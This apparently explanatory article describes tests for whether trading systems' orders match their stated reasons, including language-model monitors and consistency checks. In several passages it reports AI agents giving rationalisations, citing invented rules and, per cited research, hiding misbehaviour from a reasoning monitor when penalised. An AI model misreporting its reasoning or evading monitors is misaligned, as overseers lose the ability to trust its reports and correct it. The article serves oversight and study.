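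Reasoning text can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model monitor the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They found that this could catch shortcuts far more effectively than watching only the actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. In Google's run, the model's reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts after the damage from the misplaced penalty. A monitor that caught every mention would have found those shortcuts but missed the other 36.4%.

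An explanation written to fit the order is useless for flagging trades that do not make sense. Suppose the firm gives a language model the inputs and the finished order, and asks for a reason consistent with both. With three independent inputs, at least one will point in the same direction as a randomly chosen order seven times out of eight. The language model can nearly always cite that input, even if a software fault produced the order, and the program that compares reasons with inputs will find nothing wrong.

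A firm can also ruin a useful signal by training on it. If it penalises its agent for every reason that contradicts the inputs, the agent will probably stop giving contradictory reasons before it stops placing bad orders. It is safer to leave the flags out of the reward and send them to people who can correct the position.

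## How to test whether a decision makes sense

A reviewer can act faster on a flag that identifies a disagreement, such as one between an order and the reason given for it. Software can find such disagreements even when the right trade is unknown. Engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that people often don't know the correct output for an input but know how the output should change when the input changes. For example, a number and its negative should have the same square.

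Six tests of this kind suit trading decisions. They compare an order with its stated reason, the sources of that reason, the system's inputs, other decisions, the usual pattern of explanations, and the result of repeating the decision.

### The reason against the order

A simple program can compare a stated reason with the order on three points. For "Momentum and value support the purchase", it would find the following:

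- Direction. The sentence is about a purchase, and the order is a purchase, so they agree.
- Size. The sentence gives no size, so there is nothing to compare. The program should record this as missing information, not as a pass.
- Cited inputs. Momentum is -1 and value is -0.5, and both favour selling.

The order fails on the third point. For the program to detect this, the firm has to specify, for each system, whether a higher value of each input favours buying or selling. In the scoring formula, a higher value always favours buying. But a system that bets on prices returning to their average buys after a fall, so a momentum of -1 would support its purchase. For a neural network whose response to momentum depends on the news, the firm may have to skip this comparison and rerun the network instead.

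Language-model agents give longer and vaguer reasons, but a firm can make them easier to check by requiring a fixed format. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models playing poker against one another and against five simple programs. Before each action, a model wrote a short rationale and a machine-readable record in which it committed to an action, labelled its view of the situation and cited its evidence. A program compared the record with facts such as the estimated chance of winning the hand, and language models separately judged whether the explanation fitted.

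The program classed 21% of 2,427 explanations as rationalisations, meaning they contradicted the facts or left out something important. The language-model judges classed 43% as rationalisations, with a rate of 31% before the players had seen any shared cards and 61% once the first three were on the table. Trading agents may well also give worse explanations on days when more is happening.

The program also classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others. Rules that flag every high-risk decision mostly measure risk, which a trading firm already has size limits to control.

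The judges were better at choosing between categories than at giving scores. At least 95% of the time, they correctly identified whether a player's belief about an opponent was too high or too low. But the correlation between their scores and the opponents' actual behaviour ranged from 0.12 to 0.72, depending on the judge. A firm that uses a language model for this test should therefore ask it whether the reason contradicts the order, rather than ask it to rate how faithful the reason is on a scale from 1 to 5.

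### The reason against its sources

The next test is to look up every cited fact in the data the system received. The program checks that the item exists, that any number matches, and that the item arrived before the order. A headline that arrived at 09:03 cannot have caused an order sent at 09:00:05. The program also checks that any cited rule appears in the system's instructions. Agents on DX Terminal Pro justified sales with "Hierarchy rule #2", and a search of their instructions would have shown that no such rule existed.

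The fictional firm's sentence passes because it mentions only momentum and value, and both are in the log. A fuller reason that included the headline would also pass, because the news agency itself published the false story.

News needs the most attention when testing a decision. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, in American shares and on the prediction market Polymarket. News appeared in the models' reasons more often than past prices or the models' own holdings did.

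To judge whether a story is true, a firm can compare several reports of it. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, had several language models research a company separately. Their software splits each report into single claims, each with a subject, a direction, a date and sometimes a number. It groups claims from different reports if their meanings and numbers are close enough, and gives each group a score:

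consensus = α × support + (1 - α) × cohesion

Support is the share of reports that contain the claim. Cohesion is the average similarity of the claims in the group. α sets the relative weight of support and cohesion.

Suppose the fictional firm uses five models and sets α to 0.5. Four report that the company won the contract, and their claims have an average similarity of 0.9. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. The fifth model finds a denial on the company's website. The denial has a support of only 0.2, so the software would give it little weight, even though it is the only correct report.

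Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can suppress correct minority evidence. The problem is worse if all four models use the same agency story, because they then count as one source. A firm would do better to count separate sources and to hold the order if the company denies the story, however many models missed the denial.

### The inputs against the order

This test reruns the system without a cited input, then without an uncited one. In the earlier reruns of the 950-share order, removing the uncited news item turned the purchase into a sale, so the order fails. It also fails on the cited inputs, because removing either one makes the order larger. A reviewer would miss this second failure without comparing order sizes, since the decision is still "buy" in both cases.

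*TriEx* included a similar test of language models. Each model kept a profile of every opponent, with traits such as aggressiveness rated from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues changed one trait and left the rest of the prompt alone. The changes would turn a rating of 0.5 into 0.92 or 0.08. They ran each condition 50 times and also reran the unchanged prompt, to separate the effect of the change from chance.

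The models chose a different action about 26% of the time, and the shift was in the expected direction in almost 90% of cases. The profiles therefore influenced the models' play, but most decisions stayed the same even after a large change to one belief. If removing a cited input does not change an order, the input may still have mattered, and the decision may not have been close.

A firm can get some of the same information without reruns by asking for a provisional decision at each stage. Li and colleagues did this with 19 people and several language models, showing them prices, company accounts, market indicators, news and social-media sentiment in turn. The people's early decisions mostly matched their final ones, while the models often reversed theirs at the end.

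If the fictional system worked in stages, it would decide to sell 500 shares based on momentum, sell 650 after adding value, and buy 950 after adding news. The record would show that news reversed the decision. This reversal follows correctly from the formula, although Li and colleagues treat late reversals as a sign of instability. A late reversal is more useful for identifying the decisive input than as evidence of a fault.

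### One decision against another

Two decisions can each look sensible alone but make little sense together. Suppose that an hour after the 950-share purchase, another of the firm's agents sells nine futures contracts, each on 100 shares of the same company. Futures rise and fall with the share price, so the sale offsets most of the purchase. At a cost of 2 cents per share, the firm has spent €37 trading the equivalent of 1,850 shares to change its exposure by only 50.

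Software can catch opposing positions in the same stock by converting every position into an equivalent number of shares and adding them up. It should compare only accounts with the same mandate, because two clients can have good reasons to take opposite sides.

The firm can also test how an agent responds to a price change. Suppose an agent values the share at €21 and buys 950 shares at €20. If the price falls to €19 and nothing else changes, the expected gain per share doubles from €1 to €2, so buying only 500 would make little sense.

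In a real market, other things usually change along with the price. A falling price can itself be bad news, and in the fictional system it lowers momentum and makes the share cheaper. The firm therefore has to run this test on a copy of the system, where it can change the price while keeping the other inputs and the valuation fixed.

#### Probabilities that do not add up

Stated probabilities can conflict too. Suppose the firm asks its language model how likely the share is to beat the market by at least 1% over five trading days, and the model gives 55%. In a separate session, the firm asks how likely the share is not to do so, and the output is 60%. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%.

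An agent that traded on these answers would pay up to €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if the share falls short, and up to €0.55 for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't. At those prices, the two tickets cost €1.15 together and pay €1 in total, so the agent loses €0.15 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities rules out Dutch books if and only if it obeys the rules of probability.

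Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks based on this idea. Their score tolerates small errors, since a reasonable forecaster may answer 48% one time and 50% the next. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the score is

V = -2 × ln(√(p × (1 - q)) + √((1 - p) × q))

V is 0 when p and q add up to 1. A pair of answers fails if V is at least 0.01, which is about the score for 50% and 60%. Answers of 55% and 60% score 0.023, so they fail. The same distance from a total of 100% raises V more when the answers are close to 0% or 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% miss that total by 10 percentage points, as 50% and 60% do, but they score 0.057.

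OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on more than half of the question pairs. Newer models still have the problem. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a share's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3%, which add up to 78.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%. Someone betting against a model could guarantee an average profit of between 0.2% of the amount staked, for GPT-OSS-120B, and 20%, for Mistral Small 3.2.

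Rerunning the same question would seldom reveal these conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so most of its inconsistency was not due to chance. Its answers became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and a real headline about the company had a similar effect.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in one message, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A firm should therefore ask related questions separately when it tests a model, but together when it wants forecasts to trade on. How the questions were asked may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on similar checks.

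Once a pair of answers fails, the firm has to decide which number to believe. The nearest consistent pair to 55% and 60% is 47.5% and 52.5%, which would put the forecast behind the purchase below 50%. But this adjustment may not be the best repair. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1 by reading the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning and 2.8% when they only moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Here, the reasoning behind the 60% might show that the model never considered the headline.

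The firm also has to know which questions are related. It can list the links by hand for one company's shares, futures and options, and use a language model to search for them in larger collections. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) used a language model this way on prediction markets, and classed 1,576 cases as dependent and 40,057 as independent.

#### Choices that go round in a circle

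An agent that prefers share A to B, B to C, and C to A has no consistent ranking. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds its original share again but has less money.

Economists can detect such circles from purchases alone. If a buyer chooses one basket when another would have cost less, the choice reveals a preference for the first. Dziewulski and Lanier (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe the standard condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It rules out any circle of such preferences in which at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper. Two days of trading are enough to break it:

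| Day | Price of A | Price of B | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €20 | €10 | 40 A and 20 B | €1,000 | €800 |
| Tuesday | €10 | €20 | 20 A and 40 B | €1,000 | €800 |

Each day, the agent rejected the other day's basket even though it was €200 cheaper. The money pump index divides the total of these differences by the amount spent, which gives €400 / €2,000, or 20%. For longer records, economists average the index over all the circles that break the rule, but this soon becomes impractical. The formula in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives more than 1.1 million possible circles for just ten purchases.

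*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a measure that avoids listing them. It shrinks every budget by the same factor until no conflict remains. In this example the factor is 0.8, because the rejected baskets cost 80% of what the agent spent.

The trades in the table might still be sensible. On both days the agent bought more of the higher-priced share, which it might do if it expected rising prices to keep rising. GARP assumes that the buyer's preferences stay the same, but a share's price can change what a trader expects the share to earn. The test is therefore more reliable on artificial choices, where the firm tells the agent how likely each payoff is and changes only the prices.

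Those choices should involve few assets. In an example in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP with two goods, and about 95% do with three. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of choices, this percentage approaches 100% as the number of goods grows. Passing the test with a portfolio of 40 different stocks is therefore very weak evidence that an agent's decisions make sense.

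An agent that passes these tests once may fail them later. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), language models' results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so a firm should repeat the tests after every update. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent agent can have terrible beliefs or aims, so an agent that believed every false headline could still pass.

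### Unusual explanations

An explanation can be unusual without contradicting anything. If the firm stores the attributions for every order, it can measure how far today's are from the normal pattern. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (a - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a - μ)

Here a is the list of today's attributions and μ is the list of their averages. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each attribution varies and how they vary together.

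In the fictional system, the attributions average zero and are independent of one another. The formula then amounts to dividing each attribution by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The standard deviations are 500 shares for momentum, 800 for news and 300 for value, so

D² = (-500 / 500)² + (1,600 / 800)² + (-150 / 300)² = 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25

If the inputs follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 11.34 on 1% of days. The D² for the 950-share order is well below that cut-off, so the order passes. About 15% of days would have a more unusual explanation than this one.

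In a linear model, this test gives the same result as checking the inputs directly. Each attribution is an input multiplied by a fixed weight, and its standard deviation is scaled by the same weight, so the weight cancels out. The inputs alone give (-1)² + 2² + (-0.5)² = 5.25. This also holds for correlated inputs, because the weights cancel in the covariance matrix too.

The test becomes useful when the weights change. Suppose a faulty update triples the weight on momentum. The inputs are still ordinary, but the attribution to momentum becomes -1,500 shares. D², measured against the old pattern, rises to 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25, and the firm gets a flag.

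If the update reversed the sign of the weight instead, the attribution would be +500 shares. Its square would be the same, so D² would still be 5.25, and the test would miss an error that raised the order from 950 shares to 1,950. The firm would need to compare the signs of the attributions with those of the inputs to catch this error.

The test can also help with a neural network whose weights have not changed, because its inputs interact. Ordinary values of news and volume might together produce a very unusual attribution. The firm would have to use the same attribution method and baseline throughout, since changing either could also make an attribution look unusual.

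### Repeating the decision

A decision that changes when nothing relevant has changed deserves a closer look. The simplest check is to replay the decision, and the 950-share order passes the replay in the firm's decision record.

Another way is to wait briefly and run the system again with the latest data. In the fictional case, the news agency retracted the story on Friday. If momentum and value had not changed by then, the system's new decision would have been to sell 650 shares. But a firm that waited from Monday to Friday would have used up most of a five-day forecast. Waiting is more useful for stories that people correct within minutes.

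Delays can also test a whole series of decisions. Yu and colleagues calculated what each model in *LiveTradeBench* would have earned if it had always held its portfolio from k days earlier:

Δ(k) = return with a delay of k days - return without a delay

If the models traded at random, portfolios used after a delay should do about as well as fresh ones. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew. In American shares they hardly changed, and a two-day delay improved them by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models were not just guessing, but the evidence from shares is weak.

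The published formula also includes fewer days of returns as the delay grows. Over 50 days, a 16-day delay leaves 18 days of returns, so in a rising market the delayed portfolio would look worse even if the model had picked shares at random. This probably doesn't explain the Polymarket result, since 17 of the 21 models lost money there and a shorter period should have reduced their losses. A firm that uses this test should compare both portfolios over the same days.

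A firm can also give the same inputs to a second model. If the two models' ratings of how favourable a headline is differ, a person should read the headline. But a second model would probably rate the false headline +2 as well, because it would be given the same text.

Agreement between models doesn't necessarily make trading safer. In *TRUSTTRADE*'s simulations with three technology shares in early 2024, the average return rose from roughly 10% to 26% when the system kept only the evidence that several models agreed on, but the largest fall in value from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%.

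### Which tests fit before a trade

The cheap tests should come first, and the firm can save the reruns for orders that need them. For a system that makes its decisions with a formula or a language model, a sensible sequence would be:

| Test | What it needs | Likely time | The 950-share order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason against order | The inputs and the direction of each | Milliseconds | Fails |
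| Reason against sources | A searchable copy of the data and the mandate | Under a second | Passes |
| Decision against other decisions | Current positions, or extra questions to the model | Milliseconds for positions, seconds for questions | Passes if there is no opposite trade |
| Unusual explanation | Attributions and their history | Milliseconds for a formula, much longer for a large model | Passes |
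| Inputs against order | Reruns with one input changed | Instant for a formula, minutes for a language model | Fails |
| Repetition | Reruns, a second model or a delay | Minutes or longer | Passes |

A system that updates its quotes many times a second produces no written reasons and is too fast for reruns before each quote. In that time, the firm can check positions and perhaps compare the inputs with their normal pattern. The firm can run the slower tests afterwards on a sample of the quotes.

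Agents like those in Alpha Arena decide every two to three minutes, which leaves time to check the reason and its sources and to rerun the decision a few times in parallel. The tests on artificial choices don't involve any particular trading order, so a firm can run them before the agent goes live and after each update.

The fictional firm has plenty of time, because the headline arrived 19 minutes before the order. The firm could rate the real headline 20 times, a neutral headline 20 times, and the real one another 20 times with a second language model. If each call takes ten seconds, these 60 calls would take ten minutes, even one after another.

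The firm should use reruns for large orders, orders that failed a quick test, and a small random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the firm would not learn which problems the quick tests miss in smaller orders.

### How to respond to a flag

Blocking every flagged order would be expensive, and ignoring flags would make the tests pointless. A firm can choose among five responses:

1. Log. Record the flag and let the order go. This is enough for a small order whose reason leaves out the size.
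2. Query. Ask one specific question before sending the order, such as "Which headline supports this?" The answer has to identify a stored item, not just offer a new reason.
3. Shrink. Send a smaller order while the doubt remains.
4. Hold. Keep the order back until a person has checked it.
5. Stop. Cancel the system's open orders and switch it off. This is the right response to repeated failures of the same kind, or to a sign of faulty code, such as a sale when every input favours buying.

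The firm can calculate how much to shrink the 950-share order. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that the headline is true, and that a false headline counts as a news score of 0. The expected contribution of news is 0.6 × 1,600 = 960 shares. Momentum and value subtract 650, so the order shrinks to 310 shares. If the chance were below about 41%, the firm should not buy at all.

The right response to a flag also depends on whether the order adds risk or reduces it. A firm that holds back a purchase only misses an opportunity, but if it holds back a sale meant to limit a loss, it stays exposed while the price may still be falling. A firm should normally let a risk-reducing order through, log the flag and investigate afterwards, unless the order itself looks like the result of a fault.

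Queries and holds have to be rare enough for people to read them. The Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings received far too many for them to be useful. None of the studies of these tests held back real orders, so a firm would have to set its own thresholds, preferably by logging flags for a few weeks before letting them delay orders.

The best response to the 950-share order is to hold it. The stated reason contradicts the inputs, and the purchase depends entirely on a news headline that the reason doesn't mention. The language model also makes the same decision when the run is repeated, so the problem is more likely to be the headline than a random error by the model. The order would open a new position, so little is lost by waiting.

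A staff member calls the company before the market opens and learns that there is no contract. With the news score corrected to 0, the system proposes selling 650 shares instead, and the firm runs the tests again on that order.

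## What the tests catch, miss and wrongly flag

The fictional firm needed only one phone call to check the 950-share order. A real firm would run the same tests on thousands of orders, nearly all of them sound, and every wrong flag would delay a trade or take up someone's time. The tests are worth running only if they find faults that limits on size, price and position miss. The evidence comes from simulations, benchmarks and one large enforcement case. No published trial has compared live trading with and without checks on the reasons for trades.

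### Faults inside the limits

An agent that is wrong about what it owns can do damage without breaking a limit. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted the account records of two language-model agents in a simulation. One agent chose its own tools and steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 American stocks, without fees, using one month of past prices.

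In one test, the researchers added trades that had never happened to the agents' stored histories:

| | Flexible agent, clean | Flexible agent, corrupted | Fixed-sequence agent, clean | Fixed-sequence agent, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | -0.17% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 3.41% | 1.53% | 1.74% |
| Largest holding, average | 26.07% | 21.23% | 12.47% | 11.51% |
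| Largest holding, highest | 39.17% | 42.72% | 16.13% | 15.32% |

Both agents earned less, but their holdings became less concentrated by most of these measures and hardly more concentrated by the others. A limit on the size of a holding would therefore have caught little more than in the clean runs.

In another test, the software misreported one holding every time an agent looked it up. The flexible agent's lookups always returned zero shares, so it kept buying. Its highest concentration rose from 39% to 63%, and its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the market was going up. Anyone who reviewed only losing accounts would have missed this fault. The fixed-sequence agent's lookups always returned shares to sell, so it kept selling until it had a large short position. It lost 61% because short positions lose money when prices rise.

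Yan and colleagues conclude that such faults can escape the usual safeguards. The false histories are better evidence for this than the 61% loss, because the agent that lost 61% had positions worth on average more than six times its capital, and almost any position limit based on the broker's figures would have stopped it. The experiments measured returns and exposure but did not test whether particular limits would have blocked an order.

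A check on an agent's reasons can find a corrupted account only if it uses the broker's statement. A reason such as "I hold none of this share, so I am buying 50" matches both the order and the agent's own records, even when those records are wrong. Comparing the agent's records with the broker's statement would also catch a fault that produces no order. After Yan and colleagues fed an agent false prices, it sold all its Apple shares. The next day it still treated nine of them as its own and placed no order.

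Someone can also tamper with the model. In January 2025, the New York investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties over SEC charges that it had, among other things, failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models (SEC, 2025). It also repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. The SEC later sued Jian Wu, who had built some of the models. Its complaint alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*. Prosecutors, who also indicted Wu, allege that after the firm uncovered the scheme, he changed the models' parameters again to hide what he had done, according to the law firm Foley.

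Orders from an altered model can pass every test of whether they make sense. Suppose someone at the fictional firm lowers the weight on news from 0.8 to 0.5. The score for the 950-share order falls to 0.35, so the system buys 350 shares. An accurate reason, such as "Good news outweighs weak momentum and a high valuation", still matches the order. Removing the news still turns the purchase into a sale, and a replay still gives the same result. The attribution to news falls from 1,600 shares to 1,000. This lowers D², which measures how unusual an explanation is, from 5.25 to about 2.8, so the altered order looks more normal than the original.

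The change would eventually show up in the attributions, because those for news would vary less than before. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, a test of that spread with a 1% false-alarm rate has about an 86% chance of detecting the change after 30 trading days. Comparing the live weights with the approved copy would reveal it the same day, without using any explanations. But that comparison has to run where the model's developers cannot alter it, or they could hide the change.

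### Language models as monitors

A firm with too many orders for people to read might have a language model read them. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models. Each model received a marked trading record, with up to four records on either side, and had to classify the marked one as part of a manipulation, such as spoofing, or not. All 900 marked records were artificial, and half were manipulative. *ReguSim* also tested a set of fixed rules and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier trained on 900 other labelled records.

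| Monitor | Manipulations found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | F1, neutral names | F1, revealing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Fixed rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | 70.0% | |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% | |

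F1 combines recall and precision into one score, here averaged over 45 groups of records. In the last column, the account names hinted at their owners' roles. Replacing them with neutral names lowered the language models' scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were the same. Real manipulators are unlikely to give their accounts names that hint at their roles. Without the hints, the best language model did about as well as the fixed rules.

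The logistic regression had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples generated by the same software as the test cases, while the language models received none. It also scored 100% on spoofing and on trades timed to influence the closing price, which suggests that these artificial patterns were easy to separate. Firms seldom have hundreds of labelled manipulations, and new ones may look different. But a firm that does have many examples of a fault should try a simple classifier before paying for a language model.

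Luo and colleagues also tested whether a trader's reason helps a monitor judge an order. They took 256 orders that an older DeepSeek model had proposed in simulated trading. Software had rejected half of them for breaking a rule or exceeding what the account could support, and the monitors had to identify the rejected orders. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 rejected orders when it was given the rules, the account and the order. It accepted 19 when it also read the trader's reasoning and claim of compliance, and 2 when, still with that information, it was told to check the order explicitly. Neither change had a clear effect on the other three monitors.

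The monitors caught every rejected order that broke the limit on daily price moves or the ban on reselling shares the same day. The rejected orders they missed had all failed a check on cash, holdings or borrowing, which requires arithmetic. Ordinary software does this arithmetic reliably, and the experiment used its verdicts as the correct answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted about 14% of the rejected orders even after reading the software's verdict. A firm should therefore use software for anything that can be calculated, and a language model only for what remains, such as checking whether a sentence contradicts an order.

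Sometimes the stated reason for a trade and a price limit both expose the same fault. In one simulated session, the DeepSeek trader wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then proposed selling at that price and described the sale as complying with every rule. A reader would have spotted the contradiction, but the price limit had already blocked the order, so the stated reason was useful only for working out what had gone wrong.

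### Warning signs before a loss

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, looked for faults in the way agents write. In the main experiments, language models traded a share index, bitcoin and ether once a week for 52 simulated weeks. Software converted each written plan into a list of numbers, so that similar plans had similar lists. Xue then compared the four weeks before each trading failure with normal weeks.

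The plans seemed to become more alike before failures. Xue measured this by effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways a group of texts varies. Effective rank fell before 85% to 98% of 80 failures, depending on how the software converted the plans. For the largest loss in each of four runs, a simple classifier distinguished the weeks before the loss from normal weeks with 76% to 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

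These measurements come from the agents' written plans. Commercial models do not expose their activations, so Xue ran the finished plans through a small open model and examined that model's activations instead. Those activations showed a similar narrowing, but they reflect how the small model processes the plans, not how the agents produced them.

This result would be hard to turn into a warning system. Xue identified the failures first and then looked back at the weeks before them, whereas a firm watching an agent would not know which weeks were normal. The failures were also common. With ten in a 52-week run, the four-week periods before them would cover 40 weeks if they did not overlap. All the runs used the same three assets over the same year, so many of the 80 failures probably reflect the same market falls.

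The measure needs checking. Four texts can vary in at most three independent ways, and a larger group can vary in more, so a fair comparison needs groups of equal size. In one test, effective rank reportedly fell by 280, but 52 texts can vary in at most 51 independent ways, so the number cannot be a rank in the usual sense. A firm that wants to use this signal should first repeat the calculation around randomly chosen weeks. If plans also seem to narrow before those weeks, the narrowing is unrelated to losses.

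A falling market might also make the plans more alike, because they would all mention falling prices. Xue added random noise to the prices to test whether the signal merely reflected them, but kept the written plans unchanged, so the test cannot rule out this explanation. The signal also weakened when the models returned only target holdings, without reasons. Without them, the classifier was 86% accurate for GPT-5.5, but only 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64% for Claude Opus 4.7.

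The same paper has firmer evidence of a fault that reasons can hide. In a simulation with 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 proposed putting a combined 160% of its money into GOOGL and GOOG, two classes of shares in Google's parent company. Their prices had a correlation of 0.994, but the reasons discussed each share's momentum separately. If the two positions were equal, their combined risk, relative to putting all the money into one of the shares, would be

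√(0.8² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.994 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6

For unrelated shares of similar volatility, the figure would be only 1.13. Comparing each order with its own reason would reveal no problem. The risk software cut the pair to 9.5% of the account using simple limits that did not depend on understanding the reasons.

Xue's data also suggest that unsupported reasons and broken limits are largely separate problems. A program scored each reason for claims that the agent's data did not support, such as news missing from its prompt. In one 52-week run, the risk software intervened in 83% of the decisions with high scores and 91% of the others. That difference could be chance, so the unsupported claims did not help to predict which orders would hit a limit. A firm that wants to find both problems needs a separate check for each. The scores do not show whether the orders with unsupported reasons were any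 worse.

### Five bad orders in 10,000

Half of the records in Luo and colleagues' test were manipulative, but almost every order on a normal trading desk is sound. Suppose a firm places 10,000 orders, of which 5 are incoherent. Its test catches 80% of incoherent orders and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones:

- True flags: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- False flags: 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

Only one flag in 26 is right, although the test is wrong about just 1% of sound orders.

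The monitors in *ReguSim* had much higher false-alarm rates. When half the records are manipulative, the share of innocent records that a monitor flags is recall × (1 - precision) / precision. This gives roughly 10% for the logistic regression, 25% for Claude Fable and 62% for Kimi K3. At those rates, the firm would get about 1,000, 2,500 or 6,200 false flags. Ordinary orders would probably cause fewer, since innocent records in the test could be right next to manipulative ones.

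The firm can instead act only on orders that two tests both flag. If both tests have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, they will both flag 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.2 incoherent orders and 0.01 × 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 1 sound one. About three in four of these flags are right, but the two tests together miss slightly more faults than one test would. Acting on a flag from either test would catch 4.8 of the 5 faults but produce about 199 false flags.

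Independent errors are rare because the same thing often confuses both tests. An unusual but valid data format might trip two programs at once. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, and all four of Luo and colleagues' monitors leaned on the account names. If the false alarms of the two tests have a correlation of r, they wrongly agree on this share of sound orders:

0.01² + r × 0.01 × 0.99

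With r = 0.3, this is 0.31%, or about 31 false flags instead of 1. Two tests can also miss the same faults, such as the false headline. A second test helps the firm more if it uses different evidence, such as the broker's record of what the agent holds.

The 80% and 1% are invented, because nobody has published such rates for live orders. A firm could measure its own false-alarm rate quickly, since 10,000 orders would produce about 100 false alarms at a 1% rate. The detection rate is much harder to measure. If a test caught 4 out of 5 known faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The firm could plant a few hundred bad orders in a copy of its system, but it would mostly plant the kinds of fault it had already thought of.

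Whether a firm can afford 104 flags depends on the size of its orders. Suppose a reviewer costs €60 an hour and spends five minutes on each flag, and delaying a sound order costs €10 on average. The reviews cost €520 and the delays about €1,000, or about €380 for each incoherent order caught. The fictional firm's purchase was worth about €19,000, so preventing a 2% loss on an order that size would cover the cost. If its orders were worth €2,000, the firm would do better to log the flags and review only a sample.

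Sending the flags back to the agent would save the reviewer time, but false flags could affect the agent's later trades. Xue gave three models false reports of severe risk, and all three proposed smaller positions than they did with accurate reports. Returns were more than 8 percentage points lower for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but slightly higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each comparison covers a single simulated year, so the differences in return may be due to chance.

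### Mismatches with innocent causes

Some orders conflict with their stated reasons even though neither the agent nor the order is at fault. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), groups of small language models decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Agents took a different action from the one they had argued for in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions when they could read one another's reasons, and in 3.3% of 51,482 decisions when they could not.

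The mismatches came from the design of the experiment. The software drew each action at random, using the model's probabilities for the two answers, instead of carrying out the answer that the model wrote. If the probability of dismissal was 60%, the software would escalate the alert in 40% of cases, even if the model's written answer supported dismissal every time. Mismatches were therefore most common when the two probabilities were close.

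Trading systems also have steps between the reason and the order. A desk might combine one account's purchase of 950 shares with another's sale of 400 and send a single order for 550. Risk software may shrink an order after the agent has explained it. In Xue's 52-week simulation, such software cut GPT-5.5's proposed positions 119 times. A program that compared the final orders with the reasons would flag these changes even if every component had worked correctly. The firm should compare the reason with the agent's original proposal and record each later change and its cause.

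Rewriting the reason to match the order would be a mistake. Magistrali and Shani's software discarded contradictory reasons. When agents could read one another's reasons, in 11.0% of decisions it had the model write a new reason to fit the action, and in 16.2% it left the reason blank. This kept the experiment running, and Magistrali and Shani openly call the new reasons post hoc justifications. In a trading record, the same procedure would erase evidence of real faults along with the harmless mismatches.

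### The person who reads the flags

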